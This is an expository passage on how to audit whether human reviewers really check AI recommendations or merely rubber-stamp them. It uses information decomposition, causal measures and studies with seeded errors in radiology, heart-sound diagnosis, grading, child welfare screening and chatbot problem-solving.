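Let E be the evidence in the scan. In ordinary work, the joint probabilities are

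p(e,a,d) = p(e) p(a|e) p(d|a,e)

Setting A by hand removes the factor that ties the recommendation to the evidence:

p(e,d|do(a)) = p(e) p(d|a,e)

Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, explains that random assignment makes P(D|do(A = a)) equal to P(D|A = a). The frequencies from a randomised experiment therefore estimate the effect of setting A on D. Without randomisation, an analyst also needs to know the causal structure, because the joint distribution alone does not determine what an intervention would do.

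Randomising A changes the decomposition considerably when the target is the correct answer Y. In the extreme case, where a coin toss picks every recommendation, I(Y;A) is zero. R and U_A add up to I(Y;A), so both are zero under any formula that satisfies the three equations and allows no negative parts. That leaves U_D = I(Y;D) and S = I(Y;D|A) − I(Y;D). All such formulas therefore agree, including those that disagreed completely about the clearing reviewer.

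A third radiologist, the waverer, reads every scan correctly, follows the AI when it agrees with that reading, and tosses a coin to decide when it doesn't. If the AI's recommendations are also coin tosses, the waverer's reports are right 75% of the time. Under any of these formulas, the reports carry 0.189 bit of unique information about the patient and 0.123 bit of synergistic information.

The agreement does not extend to the decomposition with target D and sources A and H. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) states that when an intervention makes two sources independent, the redundant part becomes zero and each unique part equals that source's own effect on the target. This is true only for some redundancy measures. In the sign-off rule discussed earlier, the AI and the human were already independent, and minimum mutual information still gave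 0.311 bit of redundant information. For the waverer, the proposition gives A and H 0.189 bit of unique information each, while minimum mutual information gives them none.

A measure can have "do" in its name and still be calculated without any intervention. Liardi and colleagues describe a redundancy measure by Lyu and colleagues that uses Pearl's notation and defines unique information through an "intervened" version of a source. The formula calculates that version from observed probabilities, such as p(a|y) and p(y|d), so two identical logs give the same result even if different causal processes produced them.

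No hospital would choose its recommendations at random. Seeding errors into a small random share of cases is more realistic, but A then still mostly depends on the scan, so the frequencies in the log are not causal effects. Estimating the effect requires comparing seeded cases with unaltered ones, so the log has to record which recommendations someone altered.

The number of bits also depends on how many errors the auditor inserts, just as it depended earlier on the AI's accuracy. The reader, who rejects every wrong recommendation, adds 0.081 bit with 10 seeded errors per 1,000 scans and 0.469 bit with 100. It's better to report the share of wrong recommendations and the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects, because anyone can then calculate the bits for the error rate they expect in practice, assuming that reviewers behave the same way at that rate.

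### Information flow, SURD and causal power

In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) proposed a version of mutual information for interventions and compared it to pouring a tracer into a river. If a substance that does not occur naturally in the water turns up downstream, it must have flowed there. A seeded error works similarly, because an error that the scan does not support can reach the report only through the recommendation.

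To measure how much information flows from A to D, their method holds H fixed by intervention and varies A. Setting H does not affect the AI's recommendation, so for a reviewed decision the definition becomes

Flow(A→D) = Σ p(h) p(a) p(d|do(a,h)) log₂ [ p(d|do(a,h)) / Σ_a′ p(a′) p(d|do(a′,h)) ]

The fraction compares the probability of a decision under one setting of A with its average over all settings. If changing A never changes the decision, the fraction is always 1 and the flow is zero.

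One of their examples is another form of the identical-logs problem. A source copies the same random bit to two variables, which can stand for A and H. In one version, a third variable copies A. In the other, it copies A when A and H match and is set by a coin toss when they differ, as with the waverer. A and H always match in ordinary operation, so both versions have the same joint distribution, but the flow from A is 1 bit in the first and about 0.31 bit in the second.

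The next table shows this measure for the three radiologists, alongside the ordinary decomposition of the log and Jansma's measure of causal power. In the log, A and H always match, and half the scans show a bleed.

| | Copier | Waverer | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, target D: redundant information (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flow from A to D (bits) | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Flow from H to D (bits) | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |
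| Causal power unique to A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal power unique to H | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Redundant causal power | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Synergistic causal power | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Flow separates the copier from the reader, but its size depends on how often the AI gives each recommendation. The copier's flow of 1 bit is the entropy of A. If the AI flagged only 3% of scans, the copier's flow would be 0.19 bit, even though the copier would still defer completely.

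*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) lists properties that a measure of causal strength should have and argues that information flow fails them even on graphs with three or fewer variables. It proposes replacing A's input to D with random draws from A's usual distribution, then measuring how far the joint distribution shifts. Both measures give 1 bit for pure copying (the copier) and 0 bits for pure independence (the reader), but they score partial deference differently. The waverer gets 0.311 bits under information flow and 0.415 under the 2012 measure.

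Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, take a different approach called SURD, which divides the uncertainty about a future event into redundant, unique and synergistic "causalities" from earlier observations, plus a "causality leak" from unrecorded variables. They compared SURD with four other methods on 17 benchmark cases, from predator–prey models to turbulence, and its results were consistent with the known dependencies in every case.

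Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues present it as an advantage that SURD needs no intervention. Interventions can be expensive, unethical or impossible, as with the stock market of 2008, and they may push a system out of its natural state. But SURD uses only the joint distribution, which is the same for the copier and the reader, so it assigns both 1 bit of redundant causality. The causality leak can't distinguish them either, because it is zero in both cases when A and H predict D perfectly.

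With A as the only source, the leak equals Ent(D|A). The careful reviewer and the whimsical reviewer from the earlier example each override 10% of recommendations, so the leak is 0.469 bit for both, and we cannot use it to distinguish judgement from whim.

Jansma objects that a quantity that can be computed from the joint distribution cannot measure causation. The identical logs support this objection. Later work on the method uses more cautious language. *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025) calls the causality "observational" in its title, and *Season by season causal analysis of the continuum and velocity-resolved Hβ emission* (2026), which applies the method to a distant galaxy, interprets the terms as forms of predictability. It also notes that SURD's unique term is not generally the conditional mutual information, so an auditor shouldn't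 read the term as added information.

Jansma's own decomposition starts from interventions. It measures the causal power of a source by the largest change in the average outcome that someone could produce by setting that source:

Power(A) = max over a, a′ of { E[D|do(A = a)] − E[D|do(A = a′)] }

E stands for the average, with a signed bleed counting as 1 and no bleed as 0. The redundant power of A and H is the smaller of their two individual powers. The unique and synergistic parts follow by subtraction, as in ordinary PID. For the waverer, setting either A or H alone moves the average decision from 0.25 to 0.75, and setting both moves it from 0 to 1. This gives 0.5 redundant power, 0.5 synergistic power and no unique power.

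The rule for redundant power is modelled on minimum mutual information and has the same weakness, since it treats equal amounts as shared. Jansma acknowledges the criticism and describes the definition as deliberately simple. The split between redundant and synergistic power also depends on circumstances such as approval rates. Under a sign-off rule where the AI and the human each independently approve with probability p, the redundant part is p and the synergistic part is 1 − p. An auditor who reported causal power would therefore have to state the approval rates too.

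Causal power also has no direction, so a contrarian who signs the opposite of every recommendation gives A the same power as the copier does. It measures what a source could do, not what it usually does. Under the sign-off rule, if the AI recommends half the actions, a human's click has a power of 0.5 even if that human has never rejected anything. This measure is close to the "causal power" that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer, which they say is only one of the conditions. To learn about judgement, the auditor has to examine what happens when H changes rather than when the click changes.

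The formal measures are hard to apply in practice because an experimenter cannot set a radiologist's judgement directly, only change what the radiologist sees. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues did this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varying the available contextual information and the AI's predictions. More context improved diagnostic quality, but the AI predictions did not improve it uniformly. A reviewer whose decisions improve with better evidence is using at least some of it, unlike one who only copies the AI.

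### What each design can identify

An organisation that wants causal evidence about its reviewers has roughly four options.

| Design | What it identifies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | How often reviewers reject a wrong recommendation | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Withheld recommendations | How seeing the AI's answer changes decisions on average | Reviewers may work differently when they know no answer is coming |
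| Judgement recorded first | What the reviewer concluded about each case without the AI | Committing to an answer may itself change later decisions |
| Natural faults | How reviewers respond to real errors at work | The fault may affect unusual cases, and outcomes may be missing |

Seeded errors, such as Anthropic's swapped permission prompt, test most directly for rubber-stamping. The main difficulty is making them realistic, because an AI's own mistakes tend to fall on cases that are hard for everybody, while a wrong answer planted on a randomly chosen scan will often be obvious.

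*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a check developed for software flaws. It divides the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on independently seeded ones. If a reviewer misses 10% of seeded errors but 30% of the AI's own, the ratio is 3, and the seeding test has made the reviewer look much better than they are. The check requires a set of genuine AI errors, which an auditor may have to collect from past cases. If the AI hardly ever errs, the ratio will be very uncertain.

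The rate of seeding can also matter, because reviewers may stop trusting an AI that is often wrong. One way to limit this is to establish the system's credibility first. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues mentioned earlier, the first 10 suggestions were all correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These are large effects, but the AI was simulated, and because it was wrong 30% of the time after the opening series, the results are weak evidence of how readers would treat a system that errs once in a hundred cases.

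Withholding the recommendation in a random share of cases shows how the AI affects decisions, but not whether the reviewer checks the recommendations that are shown. It also gives only H or D for each case, so an auditor can compare averages but cannot compute a decomposition that includes both variables.

Recording H first solves that problem, but a reviewer can make a good first judgement and then not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, scored the diagnostic category and the recommended treatment plan separately. When the AI's estimate was wrong but trainees chose the right category, they changed the plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. They chose the wrong category with the right plan in only 4.3%. If the log records the category as D, the trainees look more independent than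 they are, so an auditor should use the decision that affects the patient as D.

### Physicians and a failing heart-sound AI

A trial published in November 2026 combined seeded errors with a test of judging first. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth.

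A random half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they classified each sound. The others first gave their own classification and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues expected that judging first would help physicians catch the AI's errors.

Average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. In the last block, participants who saw the AI first were right 64.58% of the time, compared with 52.08% for those who judged first. This goes against the hypothesis that judging first helps, but the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. With 24 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

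All the recommendations in the last block were wrong, so accuracy there is the catch rate. Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored zero. The participants rejected more than half of the errors, so they were not rubber-stamping in the strict sense, but they still accepted about 42% of them.

The results of the group that judged first make this more worrying. Their unassisted accuracy did not change significantly across the blocks, but in the last three blocks they were less accurate after seeing the AI's output than before seeing it, so they were giving up correct answers. In the terms used earlier, H contained information about Y that did not reach D. After the experiment, only 12.5% of all participants reported noticing the AI's decline, and only 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell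 sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI.

All participants completed the blocks in the same order, which makes the causal reading less secure. The last block also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction. Tiredness, practice or the mismatched pictures could have contributed to the drop. The stable unassisted accuracy is some evidence against these explanations, because the participants who judged first heard the same sounds and saw the same mismatched pictures before the recommendation appeared. Schlicker and colleagues still conclude that they can't tell whether the AI's errors or the mismatch mainly produced the last block's result.

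The trial also shows how poorly added information can work as a measure when an experimenter controls the error rate. Each block had five normal and five abnormal sounds. We can use the false alarms and misses in each block to calculate the ceiling on added information, Ent(Y|A), which is the uncertainty that remained after the recommendations.

| Block | AI reliability | Ceiling on added information (bits) |
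|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 |

In the third block, the recommendations carried no information about the sounds, like the coin-toss recommendations above, so the nonnegative formulas would all give the same decomposition with target Y. In the last block, the recommendations were perfectly informative, because anyone who knew they were always wrong could reverse them. Added information would be zero both for a physician who rejected all ten errors and for one who accepted all ten, so an auditor who calculated bits from that block alone would find no difference between the best possible overseer and a rubber-stamper.

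### The same wrong score under two labels

The heart-sound trial changed the recommendation itself, but an experimenter can also keep the recommendation fixed and change only its stated source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong, as the work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. A random half of the teachers were told that the score came from a colleague, and the other half that it came from an AI grading system. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the right score was easy to work out. The teachers then gave their own score.

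A teacher who left the 5 in place would be 3 points from the fair score. In the harsh version, teachers' scores were on average 1.38 points from the fair score with the colleague label and 1.58 with the AI label. Adjusted for differences between teachers and regions, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the colleague label. So teachers corrected the same harsh error less when they thought an AI had made it. In the lenient version, the corresponding distances were 1.93 and 1.81 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

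The design cleanly isolates the effect of the label, because the student work and the wrong score are identical across labels. But this effect doesn't measure scrutiny, since someone who approves every score without reading it shows no label effect. In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference, yet the teachers' scores were further from the fair score than in the harsh version. Some of the failure to correct errors is therefore not specific to AI, and an experiment without a human-labelled comparison would have made all of it look like an effect of the AI.

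Goulas and colleagues also asked the teachers how they perceived the grader. Perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect in the harsh version. They treat this as suggestive because the teachers answered these questions after giving a score.

### Wrong risk scores in child welfare

Experiments like these use invented cases or a simulated AI, and participants may behave differently when a mistake could hurt someone. An older study used a real fault in a working system. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that gives each call to its child welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20. Call workers see the score and decide whether to "screen in" the call (send it for investigation). If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from the home, it labels the call a mandatory screen-in, and workers need a supervisor's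 approval to reject it.

For some time, a glitch fed wrong inputs to the tool, so some scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the tool should have displayed and compared it with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers screened in 66% of the calls that the tool displayed as mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. The contrast was sharper when the tool underestimated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of the underestimated ones and about 30% of the rest. If they had relied only on the displayed score, the shares would have been the same. The workers were using other information, most likely the call itself and the county's records,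 which they could still consult directly.

This doesn't prove that the workers recognised the scores as wrong. A worker who ignored the tool and judged every call from the records would produce the same contrast. Workers are unlikely to have ignored the tool completely, though, because the screen-in rate for calls whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. The errors also weren't random, because the glitch affected particular inputs, such as past contact with public services, and so changed the scores of families with certain histories. Families with the same displayed score therefore differed in ways that could influence a worker directly. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that their study is retrospective, and argue that a randomised trial of wrong scores would not have been ethical.

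Like most real review logs, the study's data also lack some outcomes, because the county learned whether a family needed services only if a worker screened in the call. Among the screened-in calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were underestimated and 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers were right to send the underestimated calls for investigation, but the calls they screened out can't be checked in the same way.

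When Y is missing for one of the two decisions, the information the worker added can be almost undetermined. Suppose the AI flags 100 calls, a worker screens in 66, and investigators find that 33 of those families need help. Nobody investigates the other 34, so the log is the same whether half, none or all of those families need help. If half do, the worker's choices added no information beyond the flag. If none do, the worker added 0.255 bit within the flagged group. If all 34 do, the worker also added 0.255 bit, but by screening out families who needed help.

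Outcomes are also missing for rejected job applicants and for borrowers whom a bank has refused. Neither a larger log nor a bias correction fills this gap, but seeded cases do, because the auditor chooses cases whose answers are already known. For ordinary cases, the organisation can follow up a random sample of refusals. In child welfare, that would mean investigating some families whose calls a worker had judged not to need investigation, with staff who were already investigating as many families as they could.

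## Evidence from people solving problems with chatbots

When people answer test questions, no outcomes are missing because the researcher has the answer key. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed the answers of 667 people who worked on such questions with and without a chatbot. Riedl and Rosas later used the results to argue that a person and an AI together produce synergistic information. Their argument is worth testing closely, even though the participants were solving problems and had no AI decisions to approve.

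### A chatbot and an answer key

The questions came from a common AI benchmark and covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered a few alone and others with access to either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people working alone got about 56% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that access to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23.

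The data probably come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). The models, subjects and two-phase design match, though the main ChatBench study recruited 650 people instead of 667. The participants were online workers who each answered 3 questions alone and 9 with the chatbot, earning 10 cents for every correct answer. About half had to answer each of the nine alone before they could open the chat. The interface blocked copy and paste, so participants had to type whatever they wanted the chatbot to know.

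Chang and colleagues also ran the models without people, 50 times per question, in different formats. In the letter-only format, the model had to reply with the letter of one of the four options. In the free-text format, it could write whatever it liked before settling on an answer. Averaged over the 396 questions, their results are:

| Model | People alone | AI alone, letter only | AI alone, free text | People with AI |
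|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 71% | 87% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 39% | 64% | 71% |

The letter-only scores equal the 71% and 39% above, so Riedl and Weidmann apparently used that format to measure the AI's solo performance. With that baseline, both pairings show performance synergy, meaning that the pair is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. With free text as the baseline, only the Llama pairing shows synergy, because people with GPT-4o were 9 points less accurate than GPT-4o by itself.

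The raw gains in the table, about 20 and 10 points, are smaller than the 29 and 23 that Riedl and Weidmann report. Their figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for question difficulty and people's ability. One possible reason for the difference is that the adjusted figures describe a typical person on a typical question, which leaves more room to improve than a question nearly everyone gets right.

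### Solo ability and collaborative ability

A raw score mixes a person's ability with the difficulty of the questions they happened to get. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the two separately. In its simplest form, person u answers question i correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_u − b_i)))

Here θ_u is the person's ability and b_i is the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, which falls to 27% if the question is one unit harder.

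Riedl and Weidmann give each person a second ability, κ_u, for working with a chatbot, and also estimate an ability for the AI. If everybody gained the same amount from the AI, κ would be θ plus a constant, and one ability per person would be enough. Riedl and Rosas report that the two abilities are distinct. They compare models by expected log predictive density, which measures how much probability a model assigns to answers not used to fit it. The difference is 50.9 with a standard error of 10.2, which is strong evidence that some people are better at working with a chatbot than their solo scores would suggest.

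Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know and think, predicted collaborative ability but not solo ability. Riedl and Weidmann also found that less able people gained the most from AI, although the most able still performed best. Part of this difference in gains may come from the scale, since adding 0.8 units of ability raises a 50% chance of success to 69%, but a 95% chance only to 98%.

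The estimates are limited because nine answers with a chatbot give little information about any one person, and two models are a weak basis for a scale of AI ability. Researchers now often use item response theory to rank AI systems, but Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the usual methods were designed for. This concern applies more to the two chatbots than to the 667 people.

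### The case for synergistic information

Riedl and Rosas mention in a footnote that the study also estimates a formal PID and finds a synergistic part credibly above zero. They name the person and the AI as the sources and the "behavioral outcome" as the target, but give no interval and do not say how the study measured these variables. They also leave out the redundancy measure, although they recommend reporting it in their own guidelines. The abstract of the 2025 preprint doesn't mention a decomposition, so the estimate may come from the later version they cite.

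They report that in this study the person's and the AI's contributions add up on the ability scale. The missing redundancy measure matters because minimum mutual information usually gives a synergistic part even to sources that combine in much the same way, as simulations by Van Santen and colleagues showed. A positive synergy value from that formula would therefore be weak evidence.

Riedl and Rosas's main argument uses the same sources and target but does not depend on that estimate. They try to show that three of the four parts are too small to explain the improvement, so the synergistic part must be above zero.

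- **Unique to the human.** The improvement could be the person's solo knowledge in another form. Against this, solo and collaborative ability differ, and people improved even on questions that neither they nor the AI could answer alone.
- **Unique to the AI.** The person might just copy the AI's answer. But the unique part cannot exceed the information that the AI gives alone, which they put at about zero on questions the AI could not solve by itself. People still improved on those questions, by 0.80 with an interval from 0.59 to 1.01.
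- **Redundant.** This part cannot exceed what the human gives alone, which shrinks towards zero as questions get harder for people. Yet people switched from a wrong solo answer to a right joint one on 31–38% of the hardest questions, compared with 17–19% of the easiest.

They do not state the unit of the 0.80. If it is on the ability scale above, an increase of 0.80 would raise a 27% chance to 45%.

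Two further results are meant to rule out copying. A person who merely copies the AI should gain only on questions the AI can solve. But people who gained more on those questions also tended to gain more on questions the AI couldn't solve (correlation 0.80, interval 0.53 to 0.96). When theory of mind was zero, access to AI had no detectable benefit (estimate −0.07, interval −0.84 to 0.70). Riedl and Rosas regard this as a sign of synergistic information, since only synergistic information depends on both sources being processed together.

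### A copier who passes the test

Every bound in this argument can hold without any synergistic information. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and the AI's immediate answers are no better than an independent coin toss. In conversation, the AI works through each question and always gets it right. The person copies its answer, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

The person's solo answers H and the AI's solo answers A each carry no information about the correct answers Y, so the unique and redundant parts are zero, as the argument requires. But two unrelated coin tosses reveal nothing about Y even together, so I(Y;H,A) is zero and the synergistic part is zero too. The four parts divide up only the information in the solo answers, whereas the improvement came from work the AI did later.

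In an oversight log, A would be the answer the person saw. With that A, this person's added information is zero, so they are a rubber-stamper. The argument's mistake is to measure the AI's solo answer when the improvement came through a different AI output, the conversation.

ChatBench suggests that this happened often. With no human involved, letting GPT-4o write freely instead of answering with only a letter cut its error rate from 29% to 13%, and Llama's from 61% to 36%. If Riedl and Weidmann used the letter-only answers to decide which questions the AI could not solve, it could have solved many of those questions in an ordinary chat.

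A stricter definition of "unsolvable" reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Chang and colleagues took questions that a model got right less than 10% of the time in free text and looked at the conversations in which the person still chose the right answer. GPT-4o had given the right answer during 49% of those conversations, and Llama during 43%. In pilot data, when people switched from a wrong solo answer to a right one, the new answer matched the AI's in 63 of 66 cases.

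The correlation between gains on solvable and unsolvable questions does not rule out copying either. People who write clear prompts and accept the replies would gain on both kinds of question if the AI can often solve the "unsolvable" ones when prompted well.

In a partial reply, Riedl told Northeastern University that a person's theory of mind shows in how they prompt, which "makes the AI write a better answer". On that view, the person deserves some credit for the answer they later copied because they helped to produce it. In around 10% of the successful conversations on nearly unsolvable questions, the AI did move from a wrong or unclear answer to the right one during the exchange. Improving the AI's output is a real human contribution, but it isn't evidence that the person would have noticed if the output had been wrong.

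### From higher accuracy to bits

A rise in average accuracy can show that some mutual information exists, but which mutual information it shows depends on what the target is. Riedl and Rosas introduce the target as the behavioral outcome, but later describe knowledge about the target that may or may not show up in the observable outcome. The later description fits better if the target is the correct answer, so both readings need checking.

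Suppose first that the target is whether the joint answer is right. If everyone with a chatbot answered every question correctly, this target would never vary and so would have no entropy. The best possible collaboration would therefore contain zero bits of synergistic information.

Comparing answers with and without AI avoids this problem because the outcome then varies. Suppose accuracy is 40% without a chatbot and 60% with one, and the two groups are equally large. Knowing whether a person had access then gives 0.029 bits of information about whether they were right. But access alone gives that information, so the rise in accuracy does not show that any of it is synergistic.

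When the target Y is the correct option, higher accuracy raises the minimum information that the final answer D must contain about Y. For four equally likely options, I(Y;D) is at least 0.08 bit at 40% accuracy and at least 0.40 bit at 60%. But the copier example shows that a better D does not prove that the solo answers, H and A, contain more information when combined.

An AI that cannot solve a question may still carry information about the answer. If it never picks the correct one of four options, a reader can rule out the option it did pick, which provides 0.415 bit of information about the correct answer if the AI's mistakes are spread evenly. If an analyst instead records only whether the AI was right, A is the same on every question the AI cannot solve. A source that never varies has no unique information, and it has no synergistic information either, because it contains nothing to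 combine with the human's answer.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that item response models do not yield information-theoretic quantities. They describe PID as a "theoretical scaffold" for interpreting simpler tests and say their method maps the behavioral results onto PID's concepts. Using PID's vocabulary this way is reasonable, but they also call the unexplained improvement a lower bound on the synergistic part. Such a bound requires I(Y;H,A) to be positive on the selected questions, and none of the behavioral results measures that quantity.

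### Knowledge the person already had

A chatbot can help without supplying an answer, for example by reminding someone of a formula they learned at school. Riedl and Rosas anticipate the objection that such help only draws out existing knowledge. They reply that this is synergistic by definition, because the information appears in the outcome only when the AI triggers it and is absent from the person's solo responses.

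That holds in some cases. Suppose the person knows the answer to one of two versions of a question, and the AI's reply identifies which version is being asked. The reply and the person's knowledge may each reveal nothing about the answer alone but determine it together, as with the two coins in the earlier example.

It does not hold in general. A chatbot could reply to everything with "Are you sure? Check again", and the person could then correct half their mistakes. The reply is always the same, so it carries no information about the correct answer, alone or in combination with H. The synergistic part is therefore zero under the definition Riedl and Rosas use. The new information in D came from the person rechecking their own work.

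The decomposition depends on whether H stands for what the person answered or what they knew. If H is everything the person knew, it includes the forgotten formula, and a decomposition could count that formula as unique to the human. If H is only the recorded answer, the calculation leaves out knowledge that surfaces later. For oversight, it would be odd to classify the reviewer's own expertise as a joint product just because an on-screen prompt reminded them to use it.

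In the pilot data, 63 of 66 corrected answers matched the AI's, so only three were clear cases of a person reaching the right answer without the AI stating it. Some of the other 63 may have come from people who worked the answer out again for themselves, but the counts cannot distinguish them from people who copied.

### What zero theory of mind means

The interval for people with zero theory of mind runs up to 0.70, which lies inside the interval for the benefit on unsolvable questions, so the data are compatible with both no benefit and a large one. Riedl and Rosas also note that the study measured theory of mind but did not manipulate it, so people who scored low may have differed in other ways, such as effort.

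*Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a vendor's blog post about the study, reports that the researchers measured theory of mind by tracing it through participants' messages to the chatbot. The post is a weak source, but its account is consistent with Riedl's remark about prompting. Northeastern University reports that some participants began by asking for help with "this question" without telling the chatbot what the question was.

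If messages like that count as low theory of mind, the missing benefit has an ordinary explanation, which is that the chatbot never received the question. A search engine also can't help someone who types nothing, but that doesn't make the information it would have found synergistic.

In ChatBench, Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had stated the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, given no clear answer in 43%, and given a wrong one in 21%. In 69%, the person's first real prompt did not closely rephrase the question, and people often left out something essential. Collaborative ability in this setting may largely consist of passing on the question in full.

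### From answering questions to reviewing answers

A reviewer usually has no question to put to the AI. The radiologist's flag appears without a prompt, so skill at prompting would not help the radiologist catch a false alarm. Work with a coding agent such as Claude Code is a mixed case, because the user first writes instructions and later approves commands. A user could therefore get a high κ by writing good instructions and then approving commands carelessly, and an organisation that selected overseers by κ might choose people who rarely check anything.

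Riedl and Weidmann ask how much AI improves on a person working alone, whereas an auditor asks how much the person improves on the AI. For GPT-4o, the ChatBench results are discouraging. People using it were less accurate than the model's own free-text answers on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. Someone who accepted those answers without checking them would have scored 87%, whereas people who talked to the model scored 78%. With Llama, people were less accurate than the model's free-text answers on 39% of questions and more accurate on 44%.

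The same data contain some evidence of human judgement. Some people correctly answered questions that the model nearly always failed. In 51% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 57% with Llama, the model had not given the right answer, so the person chose it without the AI's help, either from knowledge or by a lucky guess among four options. These percentages don't measure how often people catch the model's errors, because they exclude conversations in which the person accepted a wrong answer.

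An auditor could use ChatBench more directly by taking the AI's last answer in each conversation as A, the participant's choice as D and the answer key as Y. The added information I(Y;D|A) would then measure what participants contributed beyond the AI's answer. With four options, plus a fifth value of A for conversations without a clear answer, the 7,336 conversations would give an expected plug-in bias of only about 0.004 bit. The margin of error would have to account for repeated participants and questions.

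Item response theory may be more useful to an auditor than the argument built on it. A version for oversight would estimate each reviewer's chance of rejecting a wrong recommendation from the reviewer's ability and the difficulty of spotting that error. This would help with the earlier problem that some reviewers get a harder mix of cases than others. It works only if the reviewers' cases overlap, for example because the organisation sends the same seeded errors to several people.

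## Evidence from judgements recorded before and after AI advice

In several clinical experiments, doctors recorded an initial diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The records contain Y, A, H and D for each case, so they resemble a review log much more closely than chatbot conversations do. Most research on people working with AI reports only accuracy, and the average result is discouraging.

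### How human-AI pairs perform on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, humans working with AI scored 0.64 higher than humans working alone, but 0.23 lower (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI.

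In more than 95% of these systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an overseer does. The pair beat both by 0.46 when the human was better at the task, but fell 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better. Both patterns appeared in one experiment that used AIs with 73% accuracy on each task. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

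The newest figures, from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), are no better. The study used AI agents to find papers and extract their results, this time only for generative AI. In the run of 26 October 2026, human-AI pairs beat humans alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. Only 171 comparisons, from 54 experiments, also measured the AI alone. In those, the pairs fell 0.35 short of the better of the human alone and the AI alone, or 0.20 short when eight outlying experiments were excluded.

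This shortfall is not evidence of rubber-stamping, because a rubber-stamper's decisions are exactly as accurate as the AI's. A human-AI pair can score below its AI only if the human overrides correct recommendations. On average, then, people working with a better AI overrode too many of its answers or the wrong ones.

Some of that may be due to the design of the experiments. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that the typical study had a single session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Human–AI pairs scored 0.12 above the better of the human and the AI alone in those conditions and 0.17 below it without feedback, but both intervals include zero.

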